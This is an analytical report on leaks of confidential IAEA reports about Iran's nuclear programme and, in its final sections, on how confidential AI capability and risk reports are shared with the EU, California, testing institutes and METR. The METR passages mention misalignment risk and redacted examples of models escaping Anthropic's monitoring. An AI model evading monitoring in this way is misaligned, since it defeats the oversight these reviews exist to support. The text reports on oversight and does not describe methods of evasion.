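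Iran had more reason to complain about this leak than about leaks of most quarterly reports. The notice contained a plan that Iran had only just given the agency, and the leak left Iran no time to explain the plan before other governments reacted. But the plan mattered to every government trying to save the 2015 nuclear deal. The number of centrifuges at a state-run plant also isn't much of a trade secret, and the notice apparently did not reveal how the machines worked.

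In September 2009 AP reported on an unfinished internal Secretariat paper about possible military work in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security published excerpts in early October. In one excerpt, agency analysts judged that Iran had enough information to design and build a workable nuclear bomb triggered by implosion.

The agency had already responded to the AP story by repeating that it had no concrete proof of an Iranian weapons programme. The two statements are compatible, because a country can know how to build a bomb without having a programme to build one. The analysts also regarded their work as tentative. Publishing it gave outsiders a rare look at a disagreement inside the agency, but it also made it easy to mistake a working judgement for an official finding. No restricted report to the Board contained the full assessment at the time, so ordinary access to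 Board papers can't explain this leak.

That summer, France and Israel had been complaining that the agency was holding back evidence against Iran. Several governments therefore had a motive to leak the paper, if they had it. It is equally possible that someone in the Secretariat leaked it because they thought Director General Mohamed ElBaradei was being too cautious. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

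In August 2015 AP published what it described as a draft arrangement between Iran and the IAEA for taking samples at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. The agency suspected that explosives tests related to nuclear weapons had taken place there. Under the draft, Iran would use its own experts and equipment. The US Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal at the time, and the deal's opponents took the story as proof that Iran would inspect itself.

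Director General Amano replied that such claims misrepresented how the agency would carry out its work. He had already explained that the agency was legally bound to keep the arrangement confidential, and he did not publish it. AP had reproduced the text from a document an unnamed official showed it, and some former agency officials doubted it was genuine. In September Iranian technicians did take samples at Parchin without inspectors present. The agency said its procedures, including monitoring, kept the process sound.

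So AP seems to have been right about an important fact, but Amano may also have been right that readers were drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The agency never published a final text that could settle the matter. Anyone can check a quotation from a quarterly report against the original after about a week, but a leaked draft of a secret arrangement can remain in dispute for years.

Fewer parties could have leaked the arrangement, also, because member states as a group did not have it. Iran and the agency had it, and the American negotiator Wendy Sherman said at the time that she had seen provisional versions. The leak could plausibly have come from the US side, another negotiating government or the Secretariat.

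### Agency documents in Iran's hands

In the most serious known breach, confidential IAEA documents reached Iran rather than the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that Iran had obtained the documents in the mid-2000s, and that senior Iranian officials had circulated them and used them to prepare cover stories for the agency's investigators. The evidence came from a nuclear archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran in 2018. A few days after the Journal's article, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published some of the documents.

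Israel was not a neutral source, because it opposed the talks then under way to restore the 2015 deal and the documents helped its case. But the agency later made a similar accusation. In paragraph 60 of its 31 May 2025 report, it wrote that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that this dated back some years.

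Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA called the paragraph "slanderous" and said the agency had presented no "substantiated proof or document". It demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation, and promised to keep raising the matter until the agency did. Iran did not say in this passage what the accusation was, so someone who had only the agency's public documents on 3 June would have read the denial without learning what was being denied.

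Iran's complaint about the lack of proof was fair, at least as far as the public is concerned. The agency did not show which documents Iran had, how it knew, or whether its evidence was the same as the Wall Street Journal's. It may have good reasons for this, since a list of the papers would tell other states what else Iran knows, and explaining how the agency found out could expose a source. But Iran's response was not very informative either. It attacked the agency's language and lack of evidence but did not say whether Iranian officials had ever held such papers.

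The agency's own finding makes it quite likely that the central claim is true and Iran had documents it should not have had. The Journal's account of what Iranian officials did with them is harder to confirm, because believing it requires trusting the captured archive. Still, anyone who dismisses the account has to explain why the agency reached such a firm conclusion about Iran in 2025.

If the account is right, this breach did the kind of damage that secrecy is supposed to prevent. Investigators often learn something by asking a question when the other side doesn't know they already have part of the answer. A government that has read the file can prepare an explanation that fits the evidence, or clean up a site before inspectors ask to visit it. A newspaper story about the size of Iran's stockpile gives Iran no such advantage, because Iran already knows how much uranium it has.

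If Iran obtained the documents in the mid-2000s, one of the worst breaches had already happened by 2010, when Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no violation by the agency. The lack of publicly known breaches is weak evidence that no files have been stolen, since a government that steals a file has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

How Iran got the papers is not publicly known. Member states receive Board reports but not inspection files, so an ordinary mission in Vienna is a less likely source than it would be for a Board report. The papers could have come from an agency employee, a stolen computer, an intrusion into the agency's network, or a government that had helped with the agency's investigation and kept copies.

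In November 2026 Iran was worried that people would disclose information about its nuclear programme to the United States, which had offered a reward of up to $20 million for it. According to Liechtenstein, Iran wrote to the agency that information about the programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". AP learned of this appeal from the confidential report. Iran's worry is reasonable, because people who have worked on the Iran files know things that might earn them a large reward, although there is no sign that anyone at the agency has tried to collect it.

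### Who gives reporters the Board reports?

There is little direct evidence of how the reports reach the press, because reporters protect their sources. The phrase "seen by Reuters" only means that someone showed Reuters the report. Readers can't tell from it whether that person was a diplomat, an official in a national capital or a member of the Secretariat.

Diplomats are the most likely source, mainly because so many of them have the reports. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 181 member governments had an independent 1% chance of passing on a given report. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁸¹, or about 84%. Reports could therefore leak in most quarters even if each government almost always kept its promise of confidentiality.

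The stories also show that diplomats talk to the same reporters about the same reports. Reuters quoted a senior diplomat in November 2026. In June, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* cited a "diplomatic source" who said the agency's satellite images had shown no activity at key nuclear sites since the war began. That detail is not in the report's section on recent developments, which describes other findings from the agency's satellite images. The source had probably heard it from the Secretariat or from someone the Secretariat had briefed. This does not prove that either person handed over a report, but both were willing to discuss confidential matters anonymously.

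Motive is a less reliable guide to who leaks the reports. The United States and its European allies want other governments to put pressure on Iran, and an early story about missing uranium helps them. Reuters noted in February that Washington could use the report to argue that Iran was hiding its activities. These governments also ask the Board to publish the reports, so they don't think publication would harm them. But they usually get the text published within about a week, so leaking it would be a risk that gained them only a few days.

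Other governments also have reasons to leak reports. A state friendly to Iran might want reporters to notice a passage on the damage from American and Israeli attacks, or on Iran's willingness to resume inspections. Iran has quoted restricted documents when they helped its case. Some diplomats may care little about what a report contains and trade it for a reporter's goodwill or for news from other missions.

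The regularity of the leaks fits this last explanation better than a campaign against Iran. A government that wanted only to embarrass Iran would leak only the damaging reports, but Reuters, AP and AFP get copies even when little has changed since the previous quarter. This suggests that leaking the reports has become routine, perhaps for several sources, though a single well-placed official who sent every report to every news agency would produce the same pattern.

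The Secretariat could be a source too. Its staff have the reports before anyone else, and some might want the public to see their work before governments start arguing about it. But they would risk their jobs by leaking, and once more than 180 governments have the reports, a reporter can ask many people who would risk less. The 2009 assessment is different because relatively few people outside the Secretariat could have had it. An investigation of that leak could have started with a short list of names, while an investigation of a leaked quarterly report would have to start with nearly every government in the world, including Iran's.

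## What have the leaks done to Iran's cooperation and to public scrutiny?

Iran has objected to leaks from the IAEA for more than twenty years. It argues that they endanger its nuclear plants and damage its cooperation with the agency. Little public evidence supports either claim, apart from one episode in 2010. But the benefits are also hard to prove, because the Board publishes most Iran reports about a week later.

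### How the complaint developed

In September 2005 Iran complained that Western media always had the Director General's reports before the Board met. It asked the agency to protect what inspectors learned, "considering the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". Iran quoted this complaint in a 20-page letter to Grossi, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

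In 2010 Iran also warned that if more inspection findings reached the media, its first response would be to bar the inspectors concerned. The threat came in a letter of 3 June from its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, to Director General Amano about two news stories. Reuters had reported that Iran was adding a second group of centrifuges at its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and AP had reported that inspectors had gone back to a Tehran laboratory and found equipment missing. Soltanieh blamed agency officials for the leaks and asked Amano to find and prosecute those responsible. The IAEA's *Comunicación, de fecha 8 de junio de 2010* (2010) contains his letter and both stories.

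Both stories relied mainly on anonymous diplomats, and neither quoted a leaked agency report. AP's came out on 28 May, three days before the agency gave member states the same finding in its quarterly report.

In July 2013 Iran complained mainly about what the reports contained. It objected that Amano had included the number of centrifuges and the amounts of nuclear material going in and coming out, according to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 10 July 2013 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). Iran added that the Institute for Science and International Security had published the report almost at once, along with "fictitious calculations". In December 2014 Iran complained that some news agencies had information from the reports even before the IAEA distributed them. It was still asking for an investigation, according to IRNA's *Iran says honors IAEA Safeguards in nuclear program*.

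Iran escalated further in December 2020. Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* reports that Ambassador Kazem Gharibabadi promised legal action after Reuters revealed Iran's plan for more centrifuges at Natanz. In a tweet quoted in Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*, he wrote that the report had appeared in the media before Board members "could track it down". Two months later, in his letter to Grossi, he warned that disclosures might make the agency legally responsible for the damage, but he announced no court case or arbitration.

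On 15 November 2026, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that American and European pressure had led to repeated early leaks to Western media, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). He called this a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management. It is fair to call the flaw structural, because leaks are likely under any management when more than 180 governments can read each report, but Sputnik reports no evidence that it is intentional.

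### Two complaints in one

Gharibabadi identified two problems in December 2020, the amount of detail in the reports and the flawed way of distributing them to members (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). They need different remedies. Iran would still object to the detail if the leaks stopped, because the Board usually publishes the whole text, and reporters would still get the reports early even if they contained only a few totals.

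In the 2021 letter, Iran blamed the leaks partly on GovAtom, the website where the agency posts Board papers. Iran wrote that more than 1,000 people could use it, including some who had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. Iran wanted the agency to send the reports only to the Board's members.

This would help, but perhaps not much. Suppose again that each government has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report. Cutting the readers from 181 governments to 35 would lower the chance of a leak from about 84% to about 30%. With four reports a year, at least one would still leak in roughly three years out of four. The United States and the larger European countries, which Iran suspects most, would keep their copies because they sit on the Board. Iran would need special permission to read reports about itself whenever it was not on the Board.

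Iran's remedy for excessive detail was much more drastic. It asked the agency to leave all detailed results out of its reports and briefings, and to publish nothing without Iran's consent. It cited a technical annex to its safeguards agreement, under which the agency may publish a list of its nuclear facilities and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this unit is:

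effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

If all of Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium were enriched to 60%, it would count as about 159 effective kilograms. Nearly 4,000 kg of uranium enriched to 20% would count as the same amount. Both are highly enriched uranium, but the 60% material is much closer to weapons grade, and readers who saw only the total in effective kilograms couldn't tell which one Iran had.

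Iran's safeguards agreement gives it a stronger case against publication without its consent than against the sharing of details with the Board. Governments can hardly judge a dispute over uranium without knowing how much there is and how far Iran has enriched it.

Several of Iran's other requests were modest. It wanted the agency to remind governments of their duties, investigate breaches and report regularly on how it protected information. It also suggested a confidentiality commission like the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, similar to what South Korea had proposed in 1996.

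In 2026 Iran began to complain about Grossi's public statements. He had told interviewers that Iran's 60% uranium was still there, "under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". Iran's mission in Vienna called such remarks an unauthorised disclosure, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. In an April letter to the UN, Iran's Foreign Ministry suggested that his interviews could aid further attacks. Better control of restricted reports would not resolve this complaint, because Grossi was speaking on the record.

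### How the agency and other members have replied

Grossi agrees that the leaks are a problem. At a news conference in Tehran in March 2023, he said it frustrated him when confidential reports reached the press before their official release (Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023)). In June 2025 he in turn criticized Iran, calling its acquisition of secret agency documents "bad" and contrary to the spirit of cooperation, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

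Russia agrees with Iran about the leaks but has been inconsistent about who is responsible. Its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that Western news agencies had published one report five minutes after the IAEA distributed it. He was "absolutely sure" that the Secretariat was not at fault and blamed member states that wanted to create an "unhealthy atmosphere" around Iran. After a later leak about Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov criticised the agency itself, saying that "the IAEA cannot operate like that", according to TASS.

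Ulyanov also saw one possible benefit in the leak. Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous* quotes him as saying that the text made clear there was no immediate proliferation concern, because any events it described had happened 20 years earlier.

Western governments have in effect rejected the complaint about detail, since they regularly ask the Board to publish the reports in full.

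### Did leaks cost inspectors access?

Iran has reduced the agency's access many times, and it has usually explained why. If leaks were an important cause, Iran would probably cite them often.

| When | What Iran did | Main reasons it gave | Did it mention leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stopped applying the additional protocol | Board resolutions against it | No |
| 2007 | Stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants | Security Council resolutions | No |
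| June 2010 | Barred two inspectors | False statements in a report | Yes, in public remarks |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the additional protocol and giving early notice, both of which it had resumed | A December 2020 law, the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal, and Europe's failure to deliver its side | No |
| 2021 | Refused to replace damaged cameras at Karaj | Sabotage there, and the agency's silence about it | No |
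| September 2023 | Withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors | European action at the Board | No |
| July 2025 | Suspended cooperation by law | Security, and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks | No |
| 2026 | Kept inspectors out of nearly every site | War and threats of further attacks | No |

These reasons come mostly from Iran. The 2014 note covers the early decisions, and in June 2025 Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA explained those of 2021 and 2023. Crisis Group recorded what the head of Iran's atomic agency said about Karaj, and Xinhua summarised the reasons for the 2025 law.

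The 2010 exception is the clearest link between a leak and a loss of access. On 10 June, a week after Soltanieh's threat, the agency received Iran's objection to two inspectors. Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's nuclear programme, called their findings untrue and complained that the two had disclosed them before the official review (Fox News).

But when Iran formally explained itself to the agency, it cited only "false and wrong statements" in the quarterly report of 31 May, Crail writes in *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*. The inspectors had reported that Iran was researching a way to make uranium metal at the Tehran laboratory and that the equipment was gone when they returned in April. Iran denied both. It would have raised the same objections to the report even if no diplomat had talked to AP three days before.

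The timing suggests that new sanctions were another motive. Daily News Egypt's *Iran bars two UN nuclear inspectors* pointed out that the Security Council had just imposed a fourth set. The Council did this on 9 June, the day before the agency received Iran's objection. Leaks were probably one of Iran's grievances, but it is hard to say whether Iran would still have barred the two inspectors if there had been no leaks.

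The IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) defended the inspectors and the accuracy of the agency's report but did not address the alleged leak. At the Board in September, France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of trying to "intimidate the agency". The United States called it unprecedented to ban inspectors "because they report accurately". The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, replied that a state need not justify rejecting an inspector. Soltanieh said that Iran had accepted 150 inspectors and that only about ten were usually in the country. The agency did have others to send, but according to Crail the two banned inspectors knew Iran's sensitive plants.

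The leak about Natanz in December 2020 did not cause Iran's parliament to restrict inspections, though both happened in the same week. Parliament passed the law on 1 December, and Reuters did not publish its story until 4 December. The assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior Iranian nuclear scientist, on 27 November seems to have hastened the law, although in 2025 Iran mentioned only the failures of the nuclear deal as the law's background.

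In October 2021 Iran's atomic energy spokesman threatened that Iran would review its dealings with the agency unless disclosures stopped, but said work under the safeguards agreement would continue "anyhow" (IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021)).

Since 2025 Iran has blamed the lack of access mainly on the attacks. In September 2026 it told the agency that expecting normal inspections under continuous attack was "irrational" (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). After the Board adopted another resolution on 9 September, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that its enemies had disrupted inspections by bombing its plants and were now using the disruption as an excuse to condemn it (Haberler, *İran Dışişleri Bakan Yardımcısı'ndan UAEA Yönetim Kurulu'nda alınan karara tepki*, 2026). In November Iran promised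 to resume full safeguards once "legal and actual conditions" allowed (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On the same day that Baghaei called the leaks a structural flaw, he told reporters that cooperation could not improve while the situation created by the attacks persisted.

Iran's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but it complains about leaks so often that it had no obvious reason to leave them off these lists if they were important. Leaks could still have done smaller damage that nobody records. In January 2010, for instance, inspectors seem to have heard about the uranium metal research from Iranian technicians. A technician whose remark ends up in the newspapers, and then in a dispute between ambassadors, will probably say less next time.

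### Did published detail help attackers?

Iran's allegations have become more serious over time. In the 2021 letter, Iran wrote that disclosure "brings security threats to the country", but it did not connect this to any particular attack, even though Fakhrizadeh had died only about two months earlier. In September 2026, it alleged that information exposed by earlier breaches was later used for sabotage. IRNA's short item on this, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), does not identify the information or the sabotage.

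There is no public evidence that anyone used a leaked Board report to plan an attack on Iran. The United States and Israel, which bombed Iran's nuclear plants, did not need a leak because they receive the reports as IAEA members. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for well over a decade before the bombing.

The reports could also help a saboteur, who might check the next centrifuge count to see whether an attack had worked. But the Board would usually publish the count about a week later anyway.

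Building plans, guard routines or staff names would be much more useful to an attacker, and they are more likely to be in the inspection files than in a Board report. The lack of public evidence that leaks have helped an attacker shows little about the inspection files, since a thief would keep quiet. It shows more about the Board reports, because anyone can now read dozens of them and look for details that would have helped.

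Iranian media have also argued that the agency's report of 31 May 2025 gave Israel and the United States a pretext for their attacks. The former inspector Yousry Abushady argues this in Press TV's *IAEA report in May 2025 became pretext for US-Israeli attacks against Iran* (2026). He criticises the report rather than the leak, objecting that the agency revived allegations he regards as resolved. The Board repeated the report's main findings in its resolution of 12 June, the day before the bombing began. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* quotes the resolution at length. Even without the leak, the resolution would have given Israel a pretext if it wanted one.

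### Did the agency start writing less?

No known document shows the Secretariat leaving things out of its reports because of leaks, though it would be natural to do so when it expects the reports to reach the news. Iran's complaints suggest that the reports stayed detailed. In 2013 it objected to centrifuge counts, and in 2021 to quantities of nuclear material given to the gram.

Even if the reports had become less detailed, it would be hard to blame leaks. The Secretariat expects the Board to publish most of the reports, so it has to write for the public anyway. It also has less to report when inspectors lose access, as they did in 2021 and again in 2025.

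The agency could give governments sensitive details orally, which would leave reporters no text to quote. It holds informal technical briefings on Iran, and in 2021 Iran complained that these too were full of unnecessary detail. It is unknown whether the Secretariat has moved information from the reports to the briefings. If it has, governments that follow Iran closely would lose little, but historians, and smaller missions that missed the briefings, would lose more.

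### What outsiders gained

Leaks have let independent experts analyse reports before the Board acts on them. In the best-documented example, from June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security published its analysis of the 31 May report six days before the Board voted. It traced the links between the old sites and emphasised the agency's conclusion that Turquzabad had stored material and contaminated equipment from the others. Without a leak, outsiders would probably have had to wait until after the vote to read the report.

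A group that sees a report early can still take sides in the policy debate. According to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of Iran's government, the institute also argued that the findings warranted a censure resolution and referral to the Security Council. It urged Britain, France and Germany to restore UN sanctions. People who disagreed could at least dispute its reading of the evidence, although few of them had the full report.

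This is also a documented case of public pressure on the Board. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and the old Security Council resolutions came back into force in September. But the institute probably did not change many votes, because governments had read the report themselves.

It is harder to find a leaked Iran report that corrected a misleading official account. The leak about Fordow in early 2023 comes close. The agency had told member states that Iran had substantially changed the connection between two groups of centrifuges enriching uranium to up to 60% without first informing inspectors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran complained that an inspector had reported this "inadvertently" and that Grossi had issued the report after the matter was resolved. Newspaper readers could compare the two versions, but Iran gave its own only after the leak, so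 the leak did not correct anything Iran had already told the public.

A leaked annual report has been more useful for this purpose. The full text of the report for 2019, which outsiders have only because it leaked, exposed Iran's probable mistake about the agency's budget in June 2025.

### What would have happened without the leaks?

Measuring a leak's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the public had first seen the report when the Board released it. For recent Iran reports, that was five to eight days later. Most of the supposed effects, good and bad, would have happened anyway, because governments had the text from the start and everyone else would have had it soon.

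A leak does change who describes the findings first. AFP saw the June 2026 report on Thursday the 4th and reported that the IAEA considered its lack of access a "proliferation concern". Gharibabadi, by then deputy foreign minister, replied on Saturday that the IAEA was turning a technical report into "a tool of political pressure" (Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). The Board published the text the following Wednesday. During those six days, the public had no official copy against which to check AFP's summary or Iran's objections. If the report had not leaked, the text, the Western statements and Iran's reply might all have come out on the same day.

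The February 2026 report reached the press while the United States and Iran were still in nuclear talks, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) noted. The war began the next day. Without the leak, most people would have learned what the agency knew about Isfahan only after the bombing had started.

Statistics are unlikely to show how much the leaks matter. Nearly every quarterly Iran report leaks, so there are almost no unleaked reports to compare with the rest. Reports with alarming findings also get more press coverage and anger Iran more, but they would anger Iran even if no reporter saw them.

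Disclosures of information that the agency might have published later, or not at all, are probably a better test. Iran reacted most strongly to two of these, barring the two inspectors after diplomats talked to AP and Reuters in 2010 and threatening legal action after the Natanz leak in December 2020. This fits the idea that exposing something secret does more damage than releasing a report a week early. But there are only two cases, and each came within days of a much more serious event: new UN sanctions in 2010 and the killing of Fakhrizadeh in 2020.

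## Who already receives confidential reports on AI capabilities?

No worldwide organisation has a legal right to receive capability reports, which describe what an AI system could do in tests, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. The European Commission comes closest to having this right, because it can demand test results from companies that offer advanced AI models in the EU. No treaty requires governments to write capability reports. Outside the EU, developers report to the state of California, let national institutes test their models, or show their evidence to private reviewers.

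Several international schemes are less like the IAEA than they sound. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires member states to report on how they carry out the convention, not on what AI systems can do. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel assesses existing research and can't demand data. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes developers' voluntary answers to a questionnaire on managing risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but only "as appropriate".

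| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who may read it | What the public gets | If a developer doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | A summary, in some cases | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Emergency office staff with a need to know, and officials they pass it to | The developer's own safety documents; from 2027, an anonymised yearly report on incidents | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
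| UK and US testing agreements | The institutes, from their own tests, and developers | The institute, the developer and other officials | Whatever results the institute publishes | No statutory penalty |
| International network of institutes | Member institutes | The members | Joint findings | No penalty |
| Private review | The developer | The reviewer | The review, after any redactions | Depends on the contract |

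### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties.

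Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. It gets up to 15 more working days if it submits an interim version first. The report explains how the developer tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves whether the model failed a task or just misread the question. The developer may black out text only where national security law requires it.

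The public gets much less. Developers publish a summarised report only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may cut anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the law to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office. But Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. The EU could therefore pass findings to another government without a new law, although a developer would probably object.

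California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

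The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the danger to trade secrets and security. SB 53 itself sets no penalty for an official who leaks a summary.

The EU's Model Reports contain more evidence than California's summaries, but companies don't have to submit one until a model reaches the market. California's summaries cover models that a company uses only internally, but they give officials little to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic has no plans to release. California should get a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for the model's internal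 use, while the EU's AI Office may get no Model Report on it.

### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the government's science department. Its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in August 2024 with a Commerce Department institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

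The institutes run many of the tests themselves, so they don't have to take a developer's word for the results. But no statute in either country requires developers to give them access. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Most of the testing agreements are unpublished, so their exact secrecy terms are hard to know. A US official who discloses trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year. In practice, a developer's best protection is probably that it can stop supplying models. That gives the institutes a good reason to keep secrets, but may also make them reluctant to publish results a developer dislikes.

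On 29 September 2026, the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord could lead to more information about dangerous capabilities inside the companies, but because it is voluntary, it gives nobody outside them a right to see that information.

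Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of national institutes in November 2024; China was not a founding member. By July 2025 the members had run three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises were mainly meant to improve test methods, for example by checking whether a model behaves as safely in Swahili or Korean as in English. The network publishes its joint findings, but it has no treaty, and no member has to show the others what it learned from a developer's unreleased model.

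### What did METR see that the public did not?

The best-documented case of an outsider reading a developer's confidential evidence is METR's review of several Anthropic risk reports. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It writes a full version of each report and publishes a redacted one.

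The redactions were small at first. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For a March 2026 review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages withheld from the public and judged the redactions against four criteria.

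Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July, and its public version included some unflattering facts. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, The Next Web reported.

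Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion on 20 October. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They reached these conclusions:

- Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low.
- They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave.
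- They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.
- Examples in the internal version, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second conclusion is the most worrying for the future, because each new model is more capable. If the risk is low mainly because models are weak, that reassurance will not last, even if the safeguards keep working.

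The last conclusion is the clearest evidence in any of these reviews that a redacted report can mislead. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was better at catching misbehaving models than readers of the full version would have. But METR did not publish the examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring missed a few odd cases or failed regularly. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since showing how a model escaped monitoring could help someone repeat it, and future models may learn from published text.

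Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, even though the review was critical. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the changes made after Anthropic's feedback were minor and altered no conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that the review existed, so we can't tell from published reviews alone how often reviewers disagree with developers.

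In an earlier review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) used its access to find flaws in Anthropic's February argument that its models could not automate research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

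#### The November assessment

Within weeks, METR finished a more ambitious study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

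METR's agreement with Anthropic was also better for readers. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

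This doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive since 2025, because METR had seen far more, and much of it was what a competitor would want. But the redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

METR disclosed some of the wording, so the gap between the public and private versions of the August report is easier to see here. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

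METR's own estimate for October was about two, though Brinsa notes that 1.3 or three would not have surprised its staff. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

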